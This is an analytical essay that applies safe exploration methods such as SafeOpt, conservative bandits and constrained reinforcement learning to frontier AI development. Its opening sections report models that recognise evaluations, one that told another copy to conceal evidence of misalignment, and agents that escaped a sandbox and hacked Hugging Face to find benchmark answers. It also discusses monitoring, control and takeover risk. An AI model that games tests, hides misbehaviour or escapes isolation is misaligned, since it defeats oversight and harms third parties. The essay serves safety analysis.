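A language model may behave differently when it is being measured, whereas a stimulation pattern has the same effect whether or not anyone is measuring it. While evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also reported incidents to METR, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment.

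The noise assumption requires errors to average zero *given the setting under measurement*. It fails if a model recognises tests and behaves better during them, because its safety readings are then too high on average, and repeating the tests doesn't help. The error probably also grows with capability, since a stronger model should be better at telling a test from real use. A developer that calibrated its tests on older models would therefore see a small error and underestimate the next model's error, as the operator did when the error grew by 0.1 per unit.

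METR found the overt misbehaviour reassuring in one way, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. In SafeOpt, a higher reading never lowers the estimate of safety. Here, a better result could mean that the model is safer or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR considers it impossible to tell which in a traditional evaluation before release, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

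Training on test results can create this problem even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are unsafe, and a test catches 90 percent of the unsafe ones. The test flags 18, and the 82 that pass include 2 unsafe models, or 2.4 percent. The developer then retrains the 18 until they pass, which fixes half of them and leaves the other half unsafe in ways the test no longer detects. All 100 models now pass the same test, but 11 percent of them are unsafe.

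METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, because models penalised for suspicious reasoning might learn to leave it out. People monitoring the reasoning would then lose one of their better sources of evidence.

### When the test is the unsafe step

SafeOpt certifies that a setting is safe before trying it, whereas an AI developer has to build a model before testing it. This could be an advantage. If an isolated model can do no harm, the developer can measure it before deciding whether to release it, and does not need a Lipschitz constant for that decision. The physicians could not do this, because measuring a pattern meant applying it to the patient.

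The advantage depends on the isolation, and in July 2026 OpenAI's isolation failed. According to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), some models escaped a testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were taking a benchmark called ExploitGym and looking for its answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI said the models had acted only to solve the evaluation, without malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who worked on that company's account of the incident also thought the agent had not been trying to break things.

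The harm still fell on those who had no part in the test. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also got into other third parties' environments, and that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs beforehand. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

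In a second case, during training, a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September that OpenAI had meant to block, and the company halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report published by IT之家 in November.

These incidents show that testing needs a certificate of its own. Suppose that isolation adds 2 to safety everywhere on the dial, so that a model is safe to release up to *x* = 12 and safe to test up to *x* = 16. Between 12 and 16, the usual order of building first and testing second works well, because the developer can find that a model is too dangerous and keep it locked up. Past 16, the test itself does the harm, so the developer would have to learn of the danger beforehand from earlier models. That takes a rule like SafeOpt's, which again requires *L*, an estimate of how quickly safety falls.

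In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. By November it had cut its frontier training off from the live internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the isolation, which is one way to measure how much safety the isolation adds. IT之家 describes a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this helps only if someone notices the problem in time to give the order.

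### Ways to work with imperfect readings

Developers can leave a larger margin. The LoSBO algorithm of Fiedler and colleagues needs only a limit on how large errors can be, and they don't have to average zero. If the operator knew that her instrument might read up to 1 too high, on top of its error of 0.5, she could subtract 1.5 from every reading. She would then approach 11 if the instrument did read 1 too high and 9 if it didn't, and she would be safe in both cases. A developer could get a rough idea of the right allowance by comparing what an old model did in the developer's first tests with what people have since got it to do. That estimate would be a minimum, for the reasons already given.

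Frequent testing, including during training, gives earlier warning. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Smaller steps between tests reduce the damage from random errors and from jumps, but they don't correct a bias present in every test.

Using several measures helps with bias if the measures are independent. Suppose each of three tests has a 10 percent chance of missing a danger. If the misses are unrelated, all three tests miss it 0.1 percent of the time. If half of each test's misses come from one shared cause, such as a model that recognises tests in general, all three miss it about 5 percent of the time. A fourth test with the same weakness would barely lower that figure. The developer would do better to add a measure that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

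Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity as a safety measure. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the next token of text better, and its logarithm is the cross-entropy loss. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures for OpenAI's main evaluation data, drawn from its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Assuming natural logarithms, these figures correspond to a typical probability for the correct next token of 37 percent, 40 percent, 47 percent and about 50 percent.

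Measuring perplexity involves no task that a model could cheat on, but it shows the model's position on the dial rather than its safety. Pachocki himself notes that perplexity doesn't translate directly into what a model can do, that companies use different data, and that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. Judging by the figures, a small change in perplexity can come with a large change in ability, so a limit based on it would need a generous margin.

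He proposes that developers agree not to pass a shared limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He worries that monitoring might not keep up with AI, which could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). On 30 November OpenAI's leadership backed shared limits, and *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. SafeOpt has no equivalent rule because it takes the quality of the instrument as given. On the dial, the rule would forbid the operator from turning further until she had checked her instrument, which seems sensible if the instrument might get worse as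 she goes.

A safety case brings the evidence together before a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument for AI. Besides the inability argument, a developer can argue that control measures would stop a system from causing a catastrophe, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

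Each kind of argument has a measurement problem. Inability arguments depend on how well testers drew out the model's abilities, control arguments depend on isolation and monitoring like OpenAI's, and trustworthiness arguments depend on behaviour that the model may adjust during tests. A safety case can't remove these errors, but it forces the developer to state which measurements it relies on and lets others challenge them.

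*Safety cases for frontier AI* applies the idea to developing a system as well as deploying it. OpenAI moved in that direction in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress if they do. They also recommend hiding models' step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and using live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment,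 including use inside the company.

Requiring the safety argument before the training run continues restores the order used by SafeOpt, which certifies a step as safe before taking it. But the developer then has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet, using tests of an earlier version. OpenAI concedes that new levels of capability bring "emergent complexity" that makes such arguments less rigorous than those for aircraft or nuclear power.

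## Limits on total harm: conservative bandits and constrained reinforcement learning

SafeOpt and StageOpt only try settings that they can show to be safe. Conservative bandits and constrained reinforcement learning let the learner do some harm, as long as the total stays within a limit. Most of these methods need no Lipschitz constant, which makes them attractive for frontier scaling, where nobody knows it. Many instead assume that a single trial can do only a limited amount of damage.

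### Earning room to explore

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to test new versions of its website's landing page. It can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10 percent below the current level at any point, but it has to try unproven pages to find a better one. An ordinary bandit algorithm experiments most at the start, when it has the least data, so the company could run out of cash.

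The current page is the default option. Let *r₀* be its average reward per round, and *rₛ* the average reward of whichever option the algorithm picks in round *s*. The constraint, which has to hold in every round *t*, is

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α) · r₀ · t

Here *α* is the fraction of the default's earnings that the company is willing to lose, which is 0.1 for Zonlex. Wu and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the budget:

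Zₜ = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ − (1 − α) · r₀ · t

Each round of the default adds *αr₀* to the budget. An option that earns less than (1 − *α*)*r₀* reduces it.

Suppose the default earns 1 per round. Fifty rounds earn 50 and the constraint requires 45, so the budget is 5. A round that earns nothing reduces the budget by 0.9, because the required total still rises by that much. The company can therefore run five such rounds, after which it has earned 50 against a requirement of 49.5. A sixth would raise the requirement to 50.4 and break the constraint.

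The rewards of the other options are unknown beforehand. Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative UCB, begins each round like an ordinary optimistic bandit, by finding the option with the highest upper confidence bound. It then calculates what the budget would be after playing that option, using lower confidence bounds for every option except the default. If the result is zero or more, it plays the option. Otherwise it plays the default, which adds to the budget.

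The paper assumes that average rewards are never negative, so an untried option has a lower bound of zero. In the example, the algorithm has to play the default for nine rounds before it can experiment in the tenth. As it collects more data on an option, it also revalues the earlier trials. If 1,000 trials of a new page have raised its lower bound to 0.8, all of them count as 0.8, including early ones that the algorithm first counted as zero. Another trial then uses only 0.1 of the budget, and once the lower bound passes 0.9, each trial adds to the budget.

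The algorithm doesn't need similar options to have similar rewards. A new page could be far better or far worse than any the company has tried, and the constraint would still hold, because the algorithm has saved enough to cover a round that earns nothing.

### What caution costs

Regret is the reward that a learner gives up compared with playing the best option in every round. For Conservative UCB, the worst-case regret over *n* rounds with *K* alternatives to the default grows in proportion to

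√(nKw) + Kw / (αr₀)

where *w* is a factor that grows slowly with *n*. The part under the square root is the ordinary cost of learning, and the rest is the price of the constraint. With four alternatives, *w* = 10, *r₀* = 0.5, *α* = 0.1 and a million rounds, the ordinary cost is about 6,300 and the constraint adds 800, leaving out constant factors.

A cruder method, BudgetFirst, plays only the default until it has saved enough to cover the worst-case regret of all its later exploration. With the same numbers, it would not try anything new for about 126,000 rounds.

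Halving *α* doubles the regret that the constraint adds. Wu and colleagues prove that some added regret of this form is unavoidable in the worst case, even for an algorithm that only has to meet the constraint in the final round. If an adversary chooses the rewards, the added regret of their method grows with 1/(*αr₀*)² instead of 1/(*αr₀*). They don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this faster growth.

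They also simulated a default that earned 0.5 on average, alongside one option that earned 0.6 and three that earned 0.4. With *α* = 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of an ordinary bandit algorithm. An algorithm that only had to meet the constraint by the last round had lower regret, but broke it early on.

Caution sacrifices less reward when options share a common structure. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) studies problems in which an option's reward is a weighted sum of its known features, so a trial of one advertisement also provides information about others. The total reward lost to the constraint then does not grow with how long the algorithm runs. But even precise knowledge of the default's performance does not reveal the weights, because data from the default covers only a limited range of features.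 An AI developer with years of data on its current model has a similar gap in its knowledge of the next one.

### Limits that apply to every round

A limit on total harm lets good rounds offset bad ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. Zonlex can make up for a poor day's revenue, but having had fifty good treatments doesn't mean a patient has agreed to five terrible ones.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) uses a stricter constraint that requires every round to earn at least (1 − *α*) times what the default would have earned. Surplus reward from earlier rounds can't make up for a later shortfall. In the example, a zero-reward option would be off limits even after fifty thousand default rounds.

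To learn, the algorithm blends a small share of a random action into the default action. Rewards are linear in this setting, so a blend earns the weighted average of its parts. If the default earns 1 and the random action earns at least zero, a blend with 10 percent of the random action earns at least 0.9. If the random action could lose 1, its share could be at most 5 percent to guarantee the same 0.9.

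This is similar to the small steps of safe exploration. Linearity is a strong smoothness assumption, and without it a blend of 95 percent good and 5 percent unknown could behave very differently from either one. The stricter limit therefore brings back much of the need for small steps and smoothness that the budget had removed.

### When an action changes what comes next

In a bandit problem, a bad choice in one round doesn't change the options in the next. Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and moves the learner to a new state with certain probabilities. A policy is the rule for choosing actions.

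In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) applied the idea of a budget to reinforcement learning and found it harder to use there. An action can look safe in one step but lead to a state from which the learner can no longer meet the constraint. Returning to the default policy may not help, because the learner is no longer where that policy would have been.

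A delivery robot's default policy might earn 1 per step on the road and 0.5 per step on rough ground, with a budget of 5 and *α* = 0.1. If an experiment leaves the robot on rough ground, each step of the default policy reduces the budget by 0.4, whereas in a bandit problem playing the default always rebuilds it. The robot has 12 steps to get back to the road before it breaks the constraint.

Garcelon and colleagues deal with this by assuming that, under any policy, the learner can get from any state to any other in a finite time on average, so no mistake can leave it permanently stuck. This is a strong assumption to make about powerful AI.

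They also show why guarantees of this kind concern expected rewards. Even the best possible policy could have bad luck and earn less than the default, so no algorithm could promise that its actual rewards will never fall behind. Their constraint instead compares what the algorithm's policies and the default would each earn on average.

### Keeping costs separate from rewards

A constrained Markov decision process adds a separate cost to each action and limits its expected total. The task is to find the policy that gives

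the highest E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

The cost has its own limit, *d*, which stays the same however much reward the agent collects. This suits AI better than a single budget that offsets harm against good, which would allow a developer to do a lot of harm if its models had already done enough good.

Suppose the delivery robot can drive fast, which earns 10 per trip and causes 0.3 collisions on average, or carefully, which earns 6 and causes none. With a limit of 0.1 collisions per trip on average, the best policy is to drive fast on a third of trips, chosen at random, which earns 7.33 on average and meets the limit exactly. In a small problem where everything is known, linear programming can find this policy.

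A robot that has to learn these numbers may exceed the limit while learning. One common approach penalizes each collision, raising the penalty while collisions are above the limit and lowering it when they are below. Careful driving becomes worthwhile once the penalty reaches about 13.3. If the penalty starts at zero and rises by 0.2 on each fast trip (the 0.3 expected collisions minus the limit of 0.1), the robot drives fast for 67 trips and has about 20 collisions, while the limit allows about 7 over that many trips. The method may eventually settle on an acceptable policy, but the training was unsafe. The difference between safe training and a safe final policy also matters for frontier AI, where harm can happen before a model is finished.

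Constrained policy optimization, which Joshua Achiam and others introduced in 2017, tries to keep the cost within the limit *d* at every update. It considers only policies within a fixed KL-divergence of the current one, the measure of distance from the debate about gradual deployment. It estimates which of these would meet the limit and moves to the one with the highest estimated reward. Garcelon and colleagues describe the method as an extension of earlier ones that aim for steady improvement from one policy to the next.

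Its guarantee has some slack, because the estimate comes from the old policy's experience. With a maximum KL-divergence *η* and a discount factor *γ*, which sets how much future costs count, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2η) · γ · A / (1 − γ)²

where *A* is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. If *η* = 0.01, *γ* = 0.99 and *A* = 0.01, the slack is 14, so a limit of 25 guarantees only that the cost stays below 39. Practical versions of the method approximate this calculation, which can add further error.

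Some algorithms guarantee, with high probability, that they never break the limit during learning. They need a known safe policy to start from, and the theory covers problems with a finite number of states and actions. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) compare the theoretical regret of several of them. The table applies their formulas to an invented problem with 5 states, 4 actions and a million episodes of 10 steps each. The starting policy's expected reward per episode is 1 below the best policy's, and the learner's may be at most 1 below the starting policy's. The figures are theoretical bounds that leave out constants and logarithms.

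| Algorithm | What the limit covers | Bound on total regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Any cost, in every episode | 22 million |
| DOPE | Any cost, in every episode | 10 million |
| Budget-Exploration | Reward compared with the starting policy, in total | 0.15 million |
| StepMix | Reward compared with the starting policy, in every episode | 0.16 million |

A learner can lose at most 10 million over a million episodes, because each episode is worth at most 10. The bounds for OptPess-LP and DOPE are no lower than that, so they are uninformative at this scale, although these algorithms also solve a more general problem. StepMix's bound is almost as good as Budget-Exploration's, even though StepMix must meet a much stricter limit.

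Li, Huang and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk, which should not damage itself in any episode, however well earlier ones went. Their algorithm, StepMix, mixes the starting policy with a more ambitious one and uses only mixtures whose pessimistic performance estimate meets the limit.

Still, the limit in each episode applies to the *expected* reward. Suppose the starting policy earns 10, the limit is 9 and a new policy might earn nothing. A robot that used the new policy with probability 0.1 and the starting policy otherwise would have an expected reward of at least 9 in every episode. Mixing the policies this way makes failures rarer but no less severe, so the robot could meet the constraint every time and still earn nothing in one episode out of ten.

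### Which harms a budget can cover

*VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) applies a violation budget to Bayesian optimization. The algorithm tunes vapor compression systems, the machinery in refrigerators and air conditioners. Their compressors may run slightly too hot for a short time, but not much too hot. The user chooses a function that assigns each violation a penalty based on its size, and sets a budget for the total penalty.

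The cost might be the square of the overshoot in degrees, with a budget of 10. Ten overshoots of one degree would use up the budget, as would one of 3.2 degrees. The user also sets how much of the remaining budget a single trial may use. If that share is half, the first trial must have a high probability of overshooting by no more than 2.2 degrees. With a budget of zero, the problem resembles safe Bayesian optimization. With an unlimited budget, it becomes ordinary constrained optimization, which ignores violations made along the way.

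A user can set a hard limit in this scheme by giving very large violations a cost above the whole budget. The algorithm then has to use a Gaussian process to predict how large a violation might be before it happens. A sudden drop in safety could make this prediction wrong, just as it invalidates a SafeOpt certificate. Xu and colleagues intend the method for small, brief violations, and say it should avoid any that are likely to cause system failure or irreversible damage.

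A budget does suit many of the harms that AI developers face. A new model might give worse answers, run slowly or annoy customers, and the developer can make up for all of these later. A staged release works much like a conservative bandit. If a developer sends 10 percent of requests to a new model and the rest to the old one, it keeps at least 90 percent of the old model's value, as long as the new model's answers are at worst worthless.

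The calculation changes if an answer can do real damage. If the default earns 1 per round and *α* = 0.1, an algorithm must build up a margin of *c* + 0.9 above its required total reward before it tries an option that could lose *c*. This takes 10*c* + 9 rounds of the default, which is nine rounds for an option that at worst earns nothing, about a thousand for one that could lose 100, and about ten million for one that could lose a million. If the loss has no upper limit, the algorithm can never try the option.

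Rare disasters cause a further problem because the learner may not know it is risking one. An option might earn 1.1 in nearly every round but lose ten million once in a million rounds, for an average reward of −8.9. After 1,000 trials, there is a 99.9 percent chance that the learner has seen only rewards of 1.1, and it would then conclude that the option is better than the default. Wu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the noise in rewards rarely takes extreme values and that no option's average reward is negative. For a dangerous AI model, those assumptions would exclude the rare disasters that matter most.

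### A budget for the chance of catastrophe

One way to handle an unbounded loss is to limit its probability. If catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected total cost is the probability of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has suggested limiting the existential risk each frontier company can incur per month, for example to 1 percent, as judged by outside assessors.

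Gan models a cap of this kind. The hazard is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control over AI, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [u(F) + v(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

*F* is the capability of the strongest model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *dF/dt* is how fast it is rising. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. State hazard, *u(F)*, is the danger of operating a model of capability *F*, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard, *v(F)*, is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, and it accumulates with each unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to *S* halves them. A total hazard of *H* over the whole period gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*).

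Going more slowly lowers step hazard only by leaving time for safety research, and it adds months of state hazard. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers. Capability rises through ten equal levels, with a state hazard of 0.01 per month and a step hazard of 0.02 per level. In the cases with safety research, that research adds 0.086 to *S* each month, the rate in Gan's scenario.

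| Path | Total state hazard | Total step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, no safety research | 0.10 | 0.20 | 26% |
| 20 months, no safety research | 0.20 | 0.20 | 33% |
| 10 months, with safety research | 0.07 | 0.13 | 18% |
| 20 months, with safety research | 0.10 | 0.10 | 17% |
| 10-month pause, then 10 months, with safety research | 0.10 | 0.06 | 14% |

Taking twice as long makes catastrophe more likely without safety research and slightly less likely with it. Spending the same ten extra months on a pause at the start works better, because all the knowledge from those months is available before the first advance. Breaking the path into more, smaller steps would not reduce the step hazard, just as it would not if jumps arrived at random.

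Gan's own scenario takes its central figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the transition from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would be about 40 percent. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start and chooses the productivity of safety research so that the model gives 40 percent. The calculation runs as follows:

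- Full speed has a total hazard of 1.386, which corresponds to 75 percent.
- A year of safety research multiplies this by 0.356, which leaves 0.493.
- Waiting for a year adds 0.018 of state hazard, for a total of 0.511, or 40 percent.

The 40 percent is therefore an assumption. Gan (2026) states in a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, that the numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate catastrophe risk. The estimates Gan cites from other people are much lower. One forecasting group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers had medians of 5 to 10 percent.

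A monthly cap does not necessarily keep the total low. Gan's cap for all three leading companies together is a hazard of 0.0492 per month. Staying at that cap for 30 months, the longest path the scenario allows, would build up a total hazard of 1.48, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than going at full speed. A plan can also break the cap and still greatly reduce the total. In Gan's calculations, a 12-month pause at the start that moves compute from capability research to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, but it breaks the monthly cap later on, so a regulator enforcing the cap would reject it even though one worried about the total would accept it.

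Developers need a minimum amount of safety knowledge to keep within the cap, however slowly they go. Without any, the strongest model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all compute devoted to safety, so the total is about 17 months. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take more than the 30 months available, and no plan could meet both the cap and the deadline.

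That productivity plays much the same role as the Lipschitz constant does in SafeOpt. The guarantee depends on it, the user has to supply it in advance, and nobody has measured it in the units the theory needs. Gan's model does at least make clear what a developer would have to find out before relying on a risk budget.

The budget is also hard to track. Zonlex sees its revenue every day, but a year without catastrophe does little to distinguish a company running a hazard of 1 percent a month, which has an 89 percent chance of such a year, from one running 0.1 percent, which has a 99 percent chance. The assessors would have to estimate the hazard from evaluations and safety cases, which can contain errors.

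Waiting can be harmful in this model, unlike in safe exploration, where an algorithm can stay at a safe setting and measure it indefinitely. Near the end of Gan's scenario, after about month 16 of 18, the existing models are so dangerous that pausing for an extra month with the usual amount of safety research raises the chance of catastrophe. Pausing early is usually better, though not always. If the productivity of safety research tripled as models improved, and half of the early knowledge went out of date along the way, the best time to start a 12-month pause would be month 9. The chance of catastrophe would then be 27 percent, slightly lower than the 30 percent from pausing at once.

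A company's budget also leaves out the risks that other companies or countries create. In Gan's model of two rival countries, a risk cap on the leading country lowers the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But if the other country keeps racing, the chance that either country's AI causes one rises from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most towards the end, when capability and monthly hazard are highest, which gives the rival time to catch up with dangerous models of its own.

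## Steps that cannot be taken back

An operator who finds a setting unsafe can turn the dial back, and the machine runs as before. Garcelon and colleagues made a similar assumption for reinforcement learning. But some steps in AI development cannot be undone, and safe exploration researchers have studied such steps separately.

### Exploring only where a way back exists

Reinforcement learning researchers call an environment ergodic if a learner can get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that few physical systems are ergodic. A crashed helicopter can't take off again, and careful skiers avoid slopes that lead into a valley with no lift out.

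"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety by whether the learner could get back to where it started. Suppose someone recalls a robot at a random moment. Its exploration policy is safe at level 0.9 if a single return policy would then bring it back with probability at least 0.9. That probability accounts for both bad luck and the robot's uncertainty about how its surroundings work.

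The agent needs a single return policy because it can know that a way back exists without knowing which one it is. Suppose a robot has crossed a ridge and knows that one of two paths leads home and the other ends in a pit, but each is equally likely to be the safe one. Whichever path it plans to take, it has a 50 percent chance of getting home. A developer that is sure some method of recalling a model would work, but doesn't know which, is in the same position.

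Safety also depends on how often the robot repeats an action. If each crossing carries a 2 percent chance of getting stuck, a robot that must have at least a 90 percent chance of avoiding this can make five crossings but not six. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore apply their test to whole policies, whereas SafeOpt certifies settings one by one.

Deciding whether any policy passes the test is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It averages over the worlds the robot considers possible and subtracts a penalty where they differ. If a step home works with probability 0.95 in one of two equally likely worlds and 0.85 in the other, the method counts the probability as 0.85. If the step always works in one world and never in the other, the method counts the probability as zero, although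 the true chance is 0.5. The robot may therefore avoid some places it could have left safely. The guarantee also depends on the robot's initial beliefs about its surroundings.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt's expansion rule to require a safe way back. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is meant for problems such as sending a rover across unknown terrain. The rover enters a new place only if that place is certified safe and the rover can reach it and return from it through other certified places.

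Suppose a ratchet on the dial stops the operator from turning back once she has passed 7. Her lower bound at 7 is 2, so the ordinary rule would let her continue towards 11. SafeMDP would stop her at 7, because she could not return from any setting beyond it.

SafeMDP needs SafeOpt's usual assumptions, including a safe seed, a known *L* and a bounded norm. It also assumes that there are finitely many places and that the rover knows exactly where each move will take it. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the rover explores everywhere it can safely reach and return from, up to the chosen accuracy, without getting stuck. A company releasing a model doesn't know exactly where each step will lead, because even if it has tested the model well, it can't predict everything people will do with it.

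### Trying uncertain settings with a backup

SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe stretch to reach a better region on the other side. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to do this for machines that an engineer can interrupt during a trial. A robot with a bad controller usually drifts towards an unsafe state before it does any damage, which leaves time to switch to a backup controller.

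GoSafe works in three stages:

- It runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting position.
- It starts trials from other positions, to learn where the controllers it already trusts could still recover.
- It tries unknown controllers while monitoring the robot, and switches to a trusted one if the robot reaches the edge of the region where recovery is possible.

In GoSafe, if a trial ends without a switch to the backup controller, the controller being tested joins the safe set. Under SafeOpt's assumptions about noise and the norm, and with continuous monitoring, the robot stays within its limits throughout every trial with probability at least 1 − *δ*. GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best controller overall only if that controller never takes the robot outside the region where a backup would work.

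Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm. After 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, GoSafe began trying unknown controllers. It had to interrupt most of these trials, but eventually found a separate safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pendulum never fell. A standard optimizer that learns from failures found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. The experiment used a fixed confidence factor of 3 and took 50 readings a second, so the theorem did not strictly cover it.

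AI developers could apply the same idea by monitoring a training run and stopping it at the first sign of trouble. This works only if they have enough time to stop the run before the harm occurs. In the 35 seconds that OpenAI allows for stopping a research model, an agent that acts once a second could take 35 more actions, which is tolerable if it is editing files but not if it is copying itself to an outside server.

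GoSafe also learns where its backups work before it tries anything unknown. A developer doing the same would practise shutdowns from many situations, including some where agents have already spread to other machines.

### Traps, and agents that try everything

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the trouble with untried actions. An agent can choose between two actions. One earns a reward of 1 every time, and the other leads to a trap in which it earns nothing ever again. The agent doesn't know which is which and can't find out without risking the trap. Over 1,000 rounds, however it makes the first choice, it will lose at least 500 in reward on average in one of the two possible worlds.

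In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed to eventually perform as well as possible, given their situation at the time, in any environment a computer could simulate. This is a modest standard, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it by doing as well as the trap allows. The paper proves that any agent meeting this standard will almost surely be destroyed or incapacitated, where "incapacitated" means that it loses any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself.

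The proof first shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. If it stopped trying some action, it could not be sure of doing well in a possible world that looks exactly like the real one so far, but where trying the action once more would bring maximal rewards forever. If each attempt has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004 percent.

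The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to get near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also concerns an unlimited future, so it doesn't show how soon the destruction would come. An agent can avoid destruction by giving up the guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 each time, while another gives nothing at first but may start giving 1 permanently at some unknown time. A Bayesian agent, which weighs each possible world by its probability, should try the second action at first. If that action still fails at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries it again.

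Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to leave some questions unanswered when finding out could be disastrous. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and accepted that he would never find out. SafeOpt similarly looks only for the best setting it can reach safely. A developer following this approach would have to accept that it might never learn what some levels of capability would bring.

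### Asking a mentor

An agent can also learn about dangerous actions from someone who already understands them. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it is more likely to let a mentor choose the action. Over time it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less often. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs give some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy. The user also has to trust the mentor to avoid disasters.

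Kosoy's agent acts for itself only if every hypothesis it still finds plausible implies that its advisor might take the same action. Otherwise it delegates. The advisor must never enter a trap and must sometimes choose the best action, and the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions must be finite. With an effective horizon of 10,000 rounds, total regret is on the order of 1,000 and the agent delegates around 10 times. With a horizon of 100 million, total regret is on the order of a million and the agent delegates around 100 times. These figures leave out constants that can be large and grow with the number of hypotheses.

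Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never observes how risky its actions are. It learns only by asking the mentor, and it assumes that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here *μ(x, a)* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action *a* in situation *x*, and *m(x)* is the mentor's choice in *x*. This resembles SafeOpt's smoothness assumption, but the agent does not need to know *L*. However, the guarantee is about what happens as the number of rounds grows, so an agent that doesn't know *L* can't use it to certify that its next action is safe.

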